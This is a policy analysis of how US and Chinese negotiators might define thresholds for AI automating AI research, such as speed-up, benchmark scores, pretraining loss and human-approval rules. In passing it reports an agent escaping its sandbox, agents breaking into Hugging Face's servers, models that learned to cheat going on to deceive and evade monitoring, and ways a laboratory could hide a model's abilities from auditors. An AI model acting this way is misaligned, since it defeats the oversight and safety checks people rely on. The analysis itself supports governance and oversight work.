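An agreement could measure only what research achieves, regardless of who does it. Negotiators would not have to define a task or decide which laboratory an agent works for, and a rival can see some results without access to a laboratory's records. The main candidate measures are the speed-up from AI, scores on tests of research ability, and pretraining loss. While the United States leads, a limit on test scores or loss would probably bind it first. A limit on speed-up could bind either country, because a follower can also advance quickly by copying.

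### Twice as fast as when?

Anthropic's current safety policy, in effect since July 2026, includes a speed-up threshold. *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) summarises its two conditions. First, Anthropic must observe or expect progress twice as fast as the fastest pace that lasted before AI contributed much to research. Second, automation, rather than growth in compute or other inputs, must be a plausible cause of the acceleration. The earlier version of the policy used the 2018–2024 pace as its baseline.

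OpenAI's April 2025 Preparedness Framework has a "Critical" level above the "High" level described earlier. One way to reach it is for AI to produce a generational improvement, such as the step from OpenAI's o1 model to o3, in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, and to keep up that pace for several months. This is a fivefold speedup, compared with Anthropic's twofold one, and the two companies use different baselines.

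The baseline matters because progress sped up before agents did much research. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* uses the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests into one score. The best score began to rise 90% faster in April 2024, around the time laboratories turned to reasoning models, which are trained with reinforcement learning to work through a problem before answering. Ivanov's *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%* cites an Epoch AI trend of 16.6 points a year. If that is the faster pace, the older one was about 8.7 points. A threshold set at double the newer pace would be about 33 points a year, but one set at double the older pace would be about 17, which the industry had almost reached without much automation.

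METR has tried to measure Anthropic's speed-up from inside the company. According to *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026), METR's team spent 11 weeks reviewing performance data, training compute, staffing and surveys, and interviewed about 15 employees. The team estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before, and tentatively attributed 80% of the current acceleration to AI. The estimated speed-up ranged from a factor of 1.1 to 2.9, depending on how the team analysed the benchmarks.

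A threshold of two lies in the middle of that range, so it is hard to say whether Anthropic has crossed it. Anthropic wrote in its stock-market filing that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. Cotra, who works at METR but had not seen the unredacted report, thinks the company already has. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) calls it plausible that Anthropic's mid-July models had crossed the company's early-warning threshold. A foreign government would have to make the same judgement with far less evidence.

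"Speed-up" can also refer to several quantities. Cotra estimates that doubling overall progress requires the methods for building AI to improve two to three times as fast, because the rest of the progress comes from growth in training compute, which has not accelerated. If experiments depend equally on compute and labour, labour has to speed up by roughly the square of that, or four to nine times. Good ideas also get harder to find, so Cotra guesses that the labour speed-up needed today is about ten times. Anthropic's staff informally report a figure of about 12. A treaty that used the phrase "twice as fast" without specifying what was faster could therefore apply to a laboratory where AI had barely begun to help, or to one where researchers worked ten times as fast.

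### When copying looks like automation

The three laboratories below are hypothetical, and their progress is in points a year on a common index.

| Laboratory | Pace before | Pace now | Speed-up | Reason for the change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leader | 10 | 20 | 2 | AI does much of the research |
| Follower that has just started copying | 10 | 20 | 2 | It distils the leader's models and reuses published methods |
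| Follower that has always copied | 20 | 30 | 1.5 | AI does much of the research |

The first two laboratories meet a threshold of two, but the third does not, even though AI adds ten points a year to its progress, the same as it adds to the leader's. Catch-up growth can therefore trigger the threshold without automation, or raise the baseline so much that automation fails to trigger it.

Anthropic's second condition would exempt a follower that had just started copying, but the follower would have to show why it had become faster. A Chinese laboratory might then have to document the distillation that Washington accuses it of. An American laboratory might have to disclose secrets, since Anthropic redacted METR's reasons for attributing most of the acceleration to AI.

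Catching up may also explain part of the American figures. METR's estimate for Anthropic falls from 2 to 1.4 when it includes other laboratories' models. The blogger nostalgebraist points out in *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (2024, with later additions) that OpenAI's progress roughly doubled in 2024, when agents were too weak to be the cause, while Anthropic's did so only in late 2025. Anthropic may have got the benefits of large-scale reinforcement learning a year after OpenAI. METR saw internal evidence that nostalgebraist did not, but outsiders can't tell which explanation is right, even though both companies are in the same country and publish more about their research than most.

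Growth in compute creates another unequal effect. Let s be the progress a laboratory used to make each year from better methods, c the progress it makes from more compute, and k the factor by which AI speeds up the first. Then:

overall speed-up = (k × s + c) / (s + c)

If AI triples the progress from better methods (k = 3), and better methods and growing compute used to contribute equally, the overall speed-up is 2. If the laboratory's compute isn't growing at all, c is zero and the speed-up is 3. With the same help from AI, a Chinese laboratory short of new chips would therefore cross the threshold before an American one whose compute was growing fast. The size of this effect is uncertain because the shortage would probably also limit the Chinese laboratory's experiments and so reduce k.

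The same speed-up may matter more when it happens in the leading country. If the leader doubles its pace, new capabilities arrive sooner and everyone has less time to prepare defences, whereas a follower that doubles its pace by copying reaches capabilities that already exist elsewhere. A government worried mainly about new dangers would therefore want a stricter limit for the leader, while one worried about how many countries have dangerous AI would also care about the follower's pace.

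### The same test in both countries

Testers could give a model the same research tasks in Beijing and San Francisco, such as replicating a paper or making training code run faster. The scores would give early warning, but Chan and colleagues note that existing tests mostly cover software engineering rather than inventing and choosing research ideas. Testers would therefore learn more about automation at laboratories that mostly do engineering.

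Epoch AI's index shows how a common test might work, although it measures general rather than research ability. OpenAI's o3 became the first American model to score 145 in April 2025, and a version of Alibaba's Qwen3 became the first Chinese model to do so in July. A limit at 145 would therefore have applied to the United States about three months before China. By the end of 2025, six models from OpenAI and Google had reached 150, while the best Chinese model had scored 145.3.

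Those scores have wide margins of error. The range for the best Chinese model, Qwen3-Max, was about 140 to 152, so its true score may also have been above 150. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 scored 149.93, so a limit at 150 would have narrowly exempted it. Scores also depend on how long a model is allowed to reason before answering, so a treaty would have to fix the amount of compute per question.

Even an exact score would measure only what a model can do, not how much a laboratory uses it. A company might have a model that is excellent at AI research but run it almost entirely for customers. The number of copies it can run also depends on its compute. If both countries had models with the same score and devoted the same fraction of their chips to research, the United States could run about seven times as many copies. A rule based on scores would favour the country with more chips, because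 it would treat the two as equal despite this large difference in AI labour.

### OpenAI's proposal for a shared limit

Pretraining loss needs no test questions, only text that the model has not seen. The tester lets a base model predict each token in turn and records the probability that it gave to the token that actually came next:

loss = average of −ln(probability of the correct token)

perplexity = e^loss

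A model that always gives the correct token a probability of 50% has a loss of 0.69 and a perplexity of 2. Better models have lower loss, so a ceiling on ability is a minimum value for loss.

On November 22, 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist proposed using perplexity to compare developers and set shared safety standards. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, Pachocki (2026) argues that most AI techniques use intelligence that comes from learning to predict a very large body of data. He wants developers to agree on common limits, based on perplexity and other measurements, and to stay within each limit until their ability to understand and monitor AI has improved by some concrete standard.

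Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, who run OpenAI, took up the idea on November 30. *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (Constantin, 2026) describes two principles: the limits on how far AI may exceed people can loosen as safety methods and human abilities improve, and a laboratory must show that it has adequate safeguards before it passes each limit. Altman and Brockman say that shared rules would keep cautious laboratories from falling behind, as OpenAI did when it paused some training in September after an agent escaped from its sandbox. They address the proposal to laboratories, not governments, and do not say where the first limit should be, who would check it or what would happen to a company that broke it.

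OpenAI also published the losses of its own models. According to overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026), these were about 0.99 for GPT-3.5, 0.91 for GPT-4 and 0.76 for the model that began to produce groundbreaking mathematics. OpenAI expects further transformative capabilities at losses between 0.70 and 0.68.

*Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026), an analysis for METR, fits two straight lines to this record of 13 models. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year afterwards, about seven times as fast. Going from 0.76 to 0.70 would take less than five months at the newer pace, compared with nearly three years at the older one. Negotiators who chose a limit of 0.70 in 2025 could have expected to have years to prepare for it.

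A backlog of ordinary human research, plus spare compute, could also have made the line steeper, so its slope does not prove that AI did the research. In *gw's Shortform* (2026), the commentator gw notes that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years, and that Brockman described the company's March 2026 model as two years of research arriving at once. gw does not claim to know that a backlog caused the change.

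Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, reports the philosopher Toby Ord's concern that the shape of the graph may be an artefact of the measurement. Mowshowitz doubts this but considers it possible, partly because OpenAI admits that its test set is small.

### What loss leaves out

Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, replied on December 4 with Anthropic's own loss curve in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. He calls loss an excellent research tool and offers to work on shared measures, but objects that loss does not depend on reinforcement learning, the stage that teaches models to write code and solve science problems. He also argues that a limit on loss would push laboratories towards more reinforcement learning. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, adds a further point from Anthropic's reply,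 that laboratories could use the time under a limit to find better ways to train.

Four OpenAI models illustrate the first objection. The ability scores come from Anthropic's internal version of Epoch AI's index. The last column applies a hypothetical limit that forbids any loss below 0.88.

| Model | Pretraining loss | Ability score | Allowed? |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | About 0.90 | 127 | Yes |
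| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 | No |
| o1 | About 0.90 | 142.5 | Yes |
| o3 | About 0.90 | 149 | Yes |

The limit would stop GPT-4.5 and allow two more capable models. Mowshowitz likewise finds little difference in loss between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which OpenAI released almost three years apart. Nearly all the company's progress in that period came after pretraining.

These figures also appear in *预训练损失为啥防不住强化学习带来的AI失对齐风险呢？*, an early Chinese reaction published as a column on Sina Finance (极客慢生活, 2026). The columnist sides with Kaplan and warns that a limit on loss would drive the whole industry into reinforcement learning, where a small flaw in the rewards can train a model to optimize for its score. Anthropic found in 2025 that models which had learned to cheat on programming tasks went on to deceive people and evade monitoring. The column is about safety rather than national advantage, and one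 columnist's opinion doesn't show what Beijing would accept.

Ivanov estimates that if a limit stopped all improvement in loss, progress would continue at about 52% of its normal pace, with a 95% confidence interval of 35% to 75%. He studied 19 open-weight reasoning models, whose weights anyone can download, released between January 2025 and July 2026, and used each model's loss and release date to predict its score on Epoch AI's index. Among models with the same loss, scores rose by 6.9 points per year of release date, about 52% of the 13.3 points a year gained by the best open-weight models overall. Ivanov is unsure whether the estimate applies to the closed models that most American laboratories sell, or to a world in which a limit forced every laboratory to concentrate on the later stages of training.

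A limit on pre-training perplexity may also matter less than it seems if later training, such as reinforcement learning, can turn today's base models into superhuman AI researchers. Those researchers could then build smarter AI despite the limit. In *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026) consider it plausible that today's base models are already good enough for this, but they still support the proposal as a first standard that developers could extend.

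### A common limit between a leader and a follower

If the United States and China adopted the same minimum loss, the leader would reach it first and the follower could keep improving. The top American and Chinese scores on Epoch AI's index were about nine points apart at the end of 2025. A follower that gained 13.3 points a year would close that gap in about eight months if the leader stopped improving. If the leader still gained 6.9 points a year from later training, the follower would need about 16 months.

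The follower might not catch up even then. Once its own base models reached the limit, it would also have to rely on reinforcement learning, and any remaining gap in ability would stop shrinking unless it used reinforcement learning better than the leader. Reinforcement learning takes a lot of compute, and American laboratories could reassign chips they no longer needed for bigger pretraining runs to it or to research agents. A common limit on loss would therefore tend to equalise base models but leave the American advantage in compute intact.

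Unused discoveries would also accumulate. Larsen and colleagues point out that laboratories would still have a reason to look for better pretraining methods, even if they could not use them in a new model. The leader would probably accumulate the most because it reaches the limit first. If the limit ended, or if a company broke it, a company with unused methods could quickly return to something close to its old trend. But the follower could also obtain the methods through spying or a leak, and it might still have room under the limit to use them. Larsen and colleagues would prefer a rule that also limited progress in pretraining methods, though inspectors would then have to look at the research itself.

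A limit could instead apply to each laboratory's improvement over its own past. For example, each laboratory could be barred from lowering its loss by more than 0.05 from its December 2026 level. This would avoid comparing different companies' figures, but it would also preserve the order in which they started. China would have to accept being behind for as long as the limit lasted, whereas a common limit would erode the leader's advantage.

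### Whose text?

A common limit requires a common test, which does not yet exist. *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* (Faisal, 2026) reports Kaplan's point that Anthropic and OpenAI each measure loss on their own data and in their own units, so readers can compare the shapes of their curves but not their heights. A loss of 0.76 at one company may correspond to a quite different figure at the other.

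Part of the difference arises because laboratories divide text into tokens differently, and loss is usually an average per token. If two models predict a passage equally well, with a total loss of 80, a model that divides it into 100 tokens has an average loss of 0.80, while one that divides it into 80 tokens has an average of 1.00. If the rule set a minimum loss of 0.90, only the first model would break it. Testers can remove this problem by dividing the total loss by a quantity that is the same for both models, such as the number of characters. Ivanov made a similar adjustment.

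The choice of text is harder to correct for. A model trained on a lot of Chinese will generally predict Chinese text better than an equally good model trained mostly on English. Since a lower loss brings a laboratory closer to the limit, each government would want a test on which its own models did poorly, so Washington would gain from Chinese text and Beijing from English text. Even if the two sides agreed on an equal mix of the languages, they could still disagree about how much of it should be code, science or news.

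OpenAI's test uses code from its private codebase. The code is therefore less likely to be in training data, but outsiders can't repeat the measurement. A model trained on similar OpenAI code might also do unusually well on the test. If OpenAI gave the code to Chinese laboratories for a fair comparison, it would reveal commercial secrets, and the laboratories could train on the code before the next test.

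Researchers disagree about how much it matters which text is used to measure loss. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, consider it obvious that loss on one fixed dataset cannot fairly compare models trained on different data, so they used ten benchmarks instead. Ivanov found that losses on web text, code and miscellaneous data were strongly correlated, and that the choice among them barely changed his overall result. Larsen and colleagues think a reasonable third party could make a shared dataset fairly easily. But Ivanov did not separate the models by country, and losses were less strongly correlated across individual datasets than across the mixtures. A strong correlation is enough to estimate a trend, but when results are close to an agreed limit, a small change in measured loss could determine which country is judged to have broken the agreement.

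Laboratories could also raise their loss deliberately. Larsen and colleagues give the example of a model that never produces the letter Z. It gives the correct token zero probability whenever a Z comes next, so its loss is infinite, though it may be extremely capable. A subtler model could give each such token a one-in-a-million chance, for a loss of 13.8 on that token. If one token in 200 contained a Z, this would raise the average loss by about 0.07, for example from 0.69 to 0.76. To catch such tricks, auditors would have to read the training code and data, and perhaps train the model further to bring out hidden abilities.

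This check would be easier for some Chinese models than for most American ones. Ivanov could measure open-weight models on his own computer, although DeepSeek's V4 Pro was too big for it. DeepSeek, Alibaba and Moonshot have released open-weight models, while OpenAI and Anthropic keep the weights of their best models private. American inspectors could therefore measure many Chinese base models without permission, but Chinese inspectors would need the American companies' cooperation. American inspectors would also need cooperation to measure Chinese models that had not been released.

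## Which definitions could both governments accept as neutral?

A rule can bind one country first and still be neutral, as long as that country really is closer to the danger. To judge a definition, negotiators therefore need to know more than who would cross the threshold first. They could ask four questions:

1. Does the same reading mean about the same danger in both countries?
2. Would each government still accept the rule if the two countries swapped positions?
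3. Would it cost both countries about the same to lower their readings without changing their research?
4. Can each government see the other's reading about equally well?

The capital share fails the first test because lower salaries alone can push a laboratory over the threshold. The second test separates objections to a rule from objections to being caught by it. For example, according to ChinaTechNews' *Trump rejects combining US-China AI efforts* (2026), Donald Trump said in September that he would rather not work with China on AI "because we're leading by a lot", a reason that would disappear if China led. The third test covers tricks such as hiring idle staff. The fourth matters because a government can act only on what it can see, so an otherwise fair rule might in practice apply only to the more open country.

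The answers in the table are judgements about current conditions. New export controls or a change in what companies publish could alter them.

| Metric | Same danger? | Acceptable if swapped? | Equally cheap to lower? | Equally visible? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Labour ratio | No: a small staff raises it | No | No: extra staff cost less in China | No: the public figures are American |
| Total AI labour | Partly: it omits chips for experiments | Doubtful: the leader has to wait | Roughly: both can undervalue agents' work | No: the public figures are American |
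| Total research compute | Roughly, if efficiency is similar | Doubtful: the leader has to wait | Partly: China could omit smuggled or rented chips | Partly: satellites show sites, but not what the chips do |
| Internal inference share | No: customers lower it | No | No: it is easier with many customers | Roughly: neither side publishes it |
| Capital share | No: pay and chip prices change it | No | Roughly: both can change their accounting | Roughly, for listed companies |
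| Task share | Partly: a follower's work may be easier to automate | Perhaps, with a common task list | Roughly: both can outsource | No: the public figures are American |
| Speed-up | No: copying raises it | No | Partly: it depends on the baseline | Partly: scores are public, causes are not |
| Pretraining loss | Partly: it omits later training | Doubtful: the leader has to wait | Roughly: both can tamper with models | No: open-weight models are easier to measure |

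None of these metrics passes all four tests. Total research compute and the task share come closest, but compute falls short on the second test and the task share on the fourth. A ceiling on AI labour, compute or loss always restricts the leader more. Two governments might accept a ceiling as protection from each other if they did not know which of them would lead, but Washington and Beijing know which of them would.

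Negotiators could repair some of the weaker metrics, for instance by leaving customers' compute out of the internal inference share. A metric that only one government can read is harder to repair.

### What each government can see

American laboratories publish more about how they do research, while Chinese laboratories publish more of their models. GovAI's *What If Automating AI R&D Triggers an Intelligence Explosion?* cites American disclosures including Anthropic's 26% and OpenAI's September report that its systems routinely complete research tasks that would take its staff days. Other disclosures include Anthropic's stock-market filing and METR's redacted assessments. Chan and colleagues also point to a California law that requires large developers to describe how they manage catastrophic risks from models they use internally.

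In China, Moonshot, DeepSeek and Z.ai all let anyone download the weights of their leading models. According to 周 (2026), in *从技术变革到全球治理，人工智能的发展态势与秩序构建*, Moonshot's Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters, DeepSeek's V4 Pro about 1.6 trillion and Z.ai's GLM-5.3 743 billion. Besides measuring their loss, an American agency can estimate the compute behind a training run with a common rule of thumb:

training calculations ≈ 6 × parameters used per token × training tokens

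DeepSeek's V4 Pro uses about 49 billion parameters for each token. If the company had trained it on 30 trillion tokens (an invented figure), the run would have taken about 9 × 10²⁴ calculations. But the agency could not tell from the weights whether people or AI agents had designed the training. It would also get the weights only when DeepSeek released the model, perhaps after months of internal use.

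The Chinese government can learn more about automation inside American laboratories, while the US government can learn more about what Chinese models can do. A threshold on the share of AI research tasks that are automated would mostly catch American companies, because they publish the data that would show they had crossed it, and they could respond by publishing less.

Spying probably makes the imbalance worse. AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (August 2025) argues that Chinese intelligence has the easier task, because security at American laboratories is lax, while leading Chinese companies have close ties to a state with few limits on domestic counterintelligence. It also mentions signs that American security was improving. Published Chinese work may do little to help the United States in time, since DeepSeek's R1 model, the commentary's example,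 surprised even senior American officials.

Poor visibility causes false alarms. In a simple example, one laboratory in each country has a true task share of 70%, and the threshold is 80%. If China can estimate the American figure to within five points, its estimate will be between 65% and 75%, which is too low to raise an alarm. If the United States can estimate the Chinese figure only to within 20 points, its estimate could be from 50% to 90%. If every value in that range is equally likely, one estimate in four will wrongly put the Chinese laboratory over the threshold. Under MAIM, the United States could respond by sabotaging a laboratory that had kept to the rule. The same uncertainty could also hide a real crossing, so a secretive country is more likely both to escape detection and to be punished for something it hasn't done.

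Companies in both countries could even this out by disclosing everything except their weights. Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project recommends this so that outsiders can check companies' work, according to Axios' *New warning calls for slowing race to superintelligence* (2026). He and his co-authors want a "verified slowdown" between the United States and China. Chinese laboratories would have to reveal more about how they work than American ones do now, and American companies would object to giving away their methods.

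### Projects, baselines and combinations

Negotiators could also try to reduce bias by applying the threshold to each project instead of each country. This fits the danger that worries MAIM's supporters, because AI would probably begin to improve itself inside one project, and a national average can hide that project's progress. If one laboratory has a task share of 95% and nine others of the same size have 50%, the national average is only 54.5%.

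When a metric is a total, such as compute, counting it by project favours a country with many small laboratories. Suppose the United States has three projects with 20 units of research compute each, and China has 12 with 0.7 each. A limit of 10 units per project would restrict all three American projects and none of the Chinese ones. Even if China merged all its projects, the combined project would have only 8.4 units. The American companies could comply by splitting their projects into six of 10 units each, without giving up any chips.

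A treaty would need a rule for when two laboratories count as one project. A reasonable criterion would be whether they share unreleased models, code or staff. Washington might also want to count all Chinese laboratories that publish their methods and weights as one project, since each can build on the others' work. But American laboratories can read the same papers, and the rule would penalize laboratories for publishing.

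Another option is to measure each laboratory against its own past, as Anthropic's and OpenAI's safety policies do in places. *Bare Minimum Mitigations for Autonomous AI Development* (Clymer, Duan and colleagues, 2025) describes a threshold that also compares a laboratory with itself. Under this definition, agents automate most of a laboratory's research once losing them would reduce its productivity more than dismissing half of its engineers and researchers. Applying it doesn't require converting agents' work into hours or comparing salaries in two currencies. The paper's 13 authors come from Western and Chinese institutions, including Redwood Research, Tsinghua University and Fudan University.

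The comparison is hypothetical, though, so the answer would rest on opinion. It could also disadvantage China if its laboratories have more researchers per chip. A laboratory with more researchers than its chips can support would lose little by dismissing half of them, so it would cross the threshold with less help from AI. Clymer and colleagues intended the threshold to help people discuss the risks, not to trigger a response.

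A third option is to set thresholds on several metrics and require a country to cross either all of them or any one. Chan and colleagues give examples of how one metric can help interpret another. More AI involvement in high-stakes decisions is more worrying if defects in AI's work are also increasing, and data on how laboratories use compute can show whether a rising capital share comes from training or from agents.

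The choice between "any" and "all" makes a large difference. Suppose three metrics make independent errors, each with a 10% chance of a false alarm when nothing is wrong and a 20% chance of missing a real danger.

| Rule | Chance of a false alarm | Chance of missing a real danger |
|---|---|---|
| Any one metric | 1 − 0.9³ = 27% | 0.2³ = 0.8% |
| All three metrics | 0.1³ = 0.1% | 1 − 0.8³ = 49% |

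Real errors would not be independent. For example, copying a leader's methods can raise both the task share and the speed-up, so a follower could easily trigger two false alarms at once.

### Two invented countries

Country A has many chips and explores new methods, while Country B has few chips and is catching up. Each appears twice in the table, first when AI is an ordinary research tool and then when it is advancing dangerous capabilities faster than anyone can prepare for them. The last row compares each country's AI labour with its level on the day the treaty began, when it was equivalent to 4,000 researchers in A and 250 in B.

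| Reading | A, ordinary | A, dangerous | B, ordinary | B, dangerous |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Task share | 55% | 75% | 82% | 95% |
| AI labour, in researchers | 12,000 | 60,000 | 2,000 | 8,000 |
| Speed-up | 1.4 | 2.5 | 2.2 | 3 |
| Growth in AI labour since the treaty began | 3 times | 15 times | 8 times | 32 times |

The thresholds are a task share of 80%, AI labour worth 10,000 researchers and a twofold speed-up. For the rule based on each country's own past, the threshold is fivefold growth in AI labour.

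| Rule | A, ordinary | A, dangerous | B, ordinary | B, dangerous |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any one of the three metrics | False alarm | Caught | False alarm | Caught |
| All three metrics | No alarm | Missed | No alarm | Missed |
| Two of the three metrics | No alarm | Caught | False alarm | Caught |
| Fivefold growth from own past | No alarm | Caught | False alarm | Caught |

If meeting the threshold on any one of the three metrics is enough, the definition produces a false alarm in both countries. A meets it because its many chips give it a lot of AI labour, and B meets it because it does mostly engineering, which gives it a high task share. If all three thresholds must be met, the definition misses the danger in both countries. A's task share stays at 75% because its researchers still choose the research directions, and B's AI labour stays below 10,000 because it is short of chips.

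The two-out-of-three rule makes only one error, but it wrongly catches B, because copying raises two of the three readings. The rule based on each country's own past also wrongly catches B, because B started with very little AI labour and ordinary adoption multiplied it by eight. If the treaty had begun when both countries were already using AI as an ordinary tool, A's AI labour would later have grown fivefold and B's only fourfold, so the rule would have caught A and missed B. The two governments would therefore argue about the starting date as well as the threshold.

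The "all" rule is also the easiest to evade, because a country only has to keep one reading below its threshold and can choose whichever is easiest to lower. A might keep its task share down by hiring thousands of people to do work its agents could do, while B might undervalue its agents' work. To evade the "any" rule, a country would have to keep all its readings below their thresholds.

The response to crossing a threshold determines which errors matter more. If it leads only to a meeting or a request for information, false alarms do little harm and an "any one" rule is sensible. The scientists' statement described below uses such a rule, calling for governments to register models and training runs above thresholds of compute or capability. If the response is sabotage, a false alarm could start a conflict, and an "all" rule is safer. Clymer and colleagues use an "all" rule for their more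 serious threshold. Agents must be able to reach catastrophic capabilities quickly (for example, within a year), with less than 100 times the compute that leading developers use for training, and with no more help than a handful of people with ordinary technical skills could give. The paper offers no specific metric for this threshold, because the evidence needed is hard to specify in advance.

### A rule requiring human approval

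Negotiators could also regulate what laboratories allow AI to do, instead of using numbers. In March 2024, Chinese and Western scientists met in Beijing for the International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS). IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on Red Lines in Artificial Intelligence* (2024) says that no AI system should be able to copy or improve itself unless people explicitly approve and assist. This rule also covers an AI system building a new one of similar or greater ability. The statement puts the burden of proof on developers, and a later one, IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on AI Safety as a Global Public Good*, says that they should make their case to the authorities in their own country.

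The scientists also presented the red lines to senior Chinese officials, who expressed enthusiasm, according to *Scientists Call For International Cooperation on AI Red Lines*. This is the organisers' account, and expressing enthusiasm is not a commitment. The scientists' priorities have since shifted. Tsinghua University's *Tsinghua experts and global AI leaders sign the IDAIS London Declaration* (2026) reports that the group's latest declaration concentrates on AI-enabled cyberattacks and biological misuse, and treats loss of control as one of the challenges ahead.

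The 2024 rule requires both human approval and human assistance. Approval could take a person only a second. Assistance means that people also do some of the work, so a fully automated research cycle would break the rule even if someone had approved it. But the statement doesn't specify how much help is enough. A treaty that set a minimum would need to measure people's share of the work, so it would have all the problems of the task share metric.

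Clymer and colleagues wrote their paper partly because nobody had established what counted as meaningful approval. After a two-day workshop with 20 participants, they proposed four safeguards.

| What developers should do | Before AI agents can | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| Understand the safety-critical details of how they train and test their systems | Automate most research | Prevent AI from sabotaging training or safety work |
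| Detect agents that seriously misuse compute | Automate most research | Prevent unauthorised training runs |
| Quickly tell their home government about potentially catastrophic risks | Dramatically speed up progress towards catastrophic capabilities | Give governments time to respond |
| Stop people and AI systems from stealing critical software | Dramatically speed up progress towards catastrophic capabilities | Keep dangerous AI from spreading |

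These duties are the same for every frontier developer, whatever its country's supply of chips or staff. However, two of them do little for trust between governments, or even harm it. Developers would report risks to their own government, which might not tell its rival. Security good enough to keep out foreign thieves would also keep foreign intelligence services from learning how far automation had gone. Clymer and colleagues wrote in April 2025 that most safety practices need more than two years of preparation, so even a laboratory that started then would not be ready until the spring of 2027 or later.

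A permission list would make the approval rule more concrete. In the fourteenth metric from Chan and colleagues, a company records which actions its AI systems may take and how much human review each needs. Their examples are changing production code, starting training runs, deploying models and accessing sensitive systems or data. A treaty could set the minimum review for a short list of actions. For example, agents might be free to write experimental code, but would need a named person's written approval to start a large training run and could never change the software that monitors them.

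Companies that use agents already have to decide on such permissions, so they would mainly need to write them down. Publishing the full list could expose weaknesses in a company's security, but a summary, such as stating that agents cannot change production code on their own, would be less sensitive. The list has to be specific enough to be informative but general enough to fit laboratories with different infrastructure.

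An approval rule does well on the first two tests of neutrality. An AI system that can build its successor without permission is dangerous in either country, and neither government would obviously want a different rule if the two swapped places. A laboratory also does not cross the rule's threshold merely because it has more chips, fewer researchers or lower salaries.

A laboratory's size still affects the burden of review. If agents at a large laboratory proposed 5,000 experiments a day and ten people reviewed them for eight hours each, the reviewers would have less than a minute for each experiment. With the same number of reviewers and a seventh as many experiments, a smaller laboratory would have almost seven minutes for each. If only the 20 largest runs at the large laboratory needed approval, its reviewers could spend four hours on each. But a fixed size limit would exempt most runs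 at small laboratories, which include most Chinese ones, much as a compute threshold would.

The rule does worst on the last two tests. A laboratory in either country can comply on paper with almost no effort by telling staff to approve everything. Chan and colleagues warn that exceptions may be easy to get and that approval can be "perfunctory". Even if an inspector saw a signature on every training run, they would learn little about whether anyone had understood the request. A foreign government would not see the signatures or the discussions behind them.

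Inspectors could make approval harder to fake. They could record how long reviewers spend on requests and how many they reject, and interview them about runs they approved. They could also plant faulty requests, much as companies stage AI sabotage to test their monitoring. If reviewers approved 90 out of 100 requests that they should have rejected, approval at that laboratory would be little evidence of careful review. These checks would require inspectors inside the laboratory, who would have to keep the planted requests secret from the staff. The approval rule avoids most arguments about national size but needs more intrusive inspection than a count of chips.

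### Official language on human control

China's government has come closer than the US government to describing automated AI research as a danger. The Straits Times' *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026) traces the idea through Chinese policy. A 2024 safety framework said that future AI might acquire resources, copy itself and compete with humans for control, and the 2025 version added the possibility of a sudden leap in intelligence. In July 2026, Xi Jinping said that AI should "always remain under human control".

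The third version of the framework, published in September 2026, refers directly to "recursive self-improvement" and calls for vigilance about whether its speed and direction could exceed human control. *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026), by the American research institute MIRI, quotes the passage. The paper compiles Chinese statements that show a willingness to cooperate, so it leaves out contrary evidence.

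The *Qiushi* essay on an intelligence explosion, *如何应对人工智能全球治理的现实挑战*, appeared two months later. In it, 青 (2026) writes that frontier models already show signs of escaping human constraints and calls for safety red lines that nobody may cross. According to jacquesthibs, the China analyst Matt Sheehan considers this the strongest language on existential risk to appear in such an authoritative outlet. The journal's website repeated the warning on November 27 in *人工智能全球治理面临哪些现实挑战* (求是网, 2026), so it was probably deliberate.

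Even the meaning of the central term is uncertain. Some Chinese readers understand 智能爆发, the essay's phrase for an intelligence explosion, as a looser "burst" of intelligence, so a treaty in two languages would have to define the term.

The essay also suggests that Beijing might resist a common numerical threshold. 青 defends each country's right to choose its own form of regulation, opposes a single template and criticises export controls. The essay recommends starting with less sensitive subjects, such as climate warnings and disaster relief, and few subjects are more sensitive than work inside AI laboratories. But 青 also complains that the lack of common thresholds for dealing with software vulnerabilities has delayed countries' responses, so the essay does not reject shared thresholds in principle.

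Permission lists may be easier for Beijing to accept, because Chinese guidance already uses similar ideas. Under guidelines from May 2026, users should keep the final say over agents' autonomous decisions. After OpenAI's agents broke into the servers of the model-sharing company Hugging Face, 钟 (2026) argued in *谁来背人工智能可能失控这口“锅”？*, on the *Qiushi* website, that agents need clear decision permissions, limits on their behaviour and a way to trace what they did. Both texts are about agents in general, and neither specifies who should approve an AI system's work on its successor.

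Washington mostly talks about AI as a race. In September, Trump accepted that the United States could have "guardrails" but named none, and said that "whoever wins AI wins", according to ChinaTechNews' *US Must Beat China In AI Race, Regulation Can Wait* (2026). ChinaTechNews' *Chinese Policy Analyst Attacks America's New 'Super Intelligence'* (2026) reports that later that month he signed an order giving regulators 60 days to define "super intelligence", and that the White House obtained a voluntary safety agreement from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and other companies. Beijing's foreign ministry said it "attaches importance" to the new term, according to CNA's *China says it 'respects' Trump's 'super intelligence' switch from AI* (2026). But Trump uses the term for AI in general, so even a definition both governments accepted might not cover research automation.

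The United States and China both signed the Bletchley Declaration, from the British government's AI summit in November 2023. It says that AI should be safe, "human-centric, trustworthy and responsible". This is weaker than Xi's wording because a system can serve people without being under their control. The phrase also does not address AI that improves AI.

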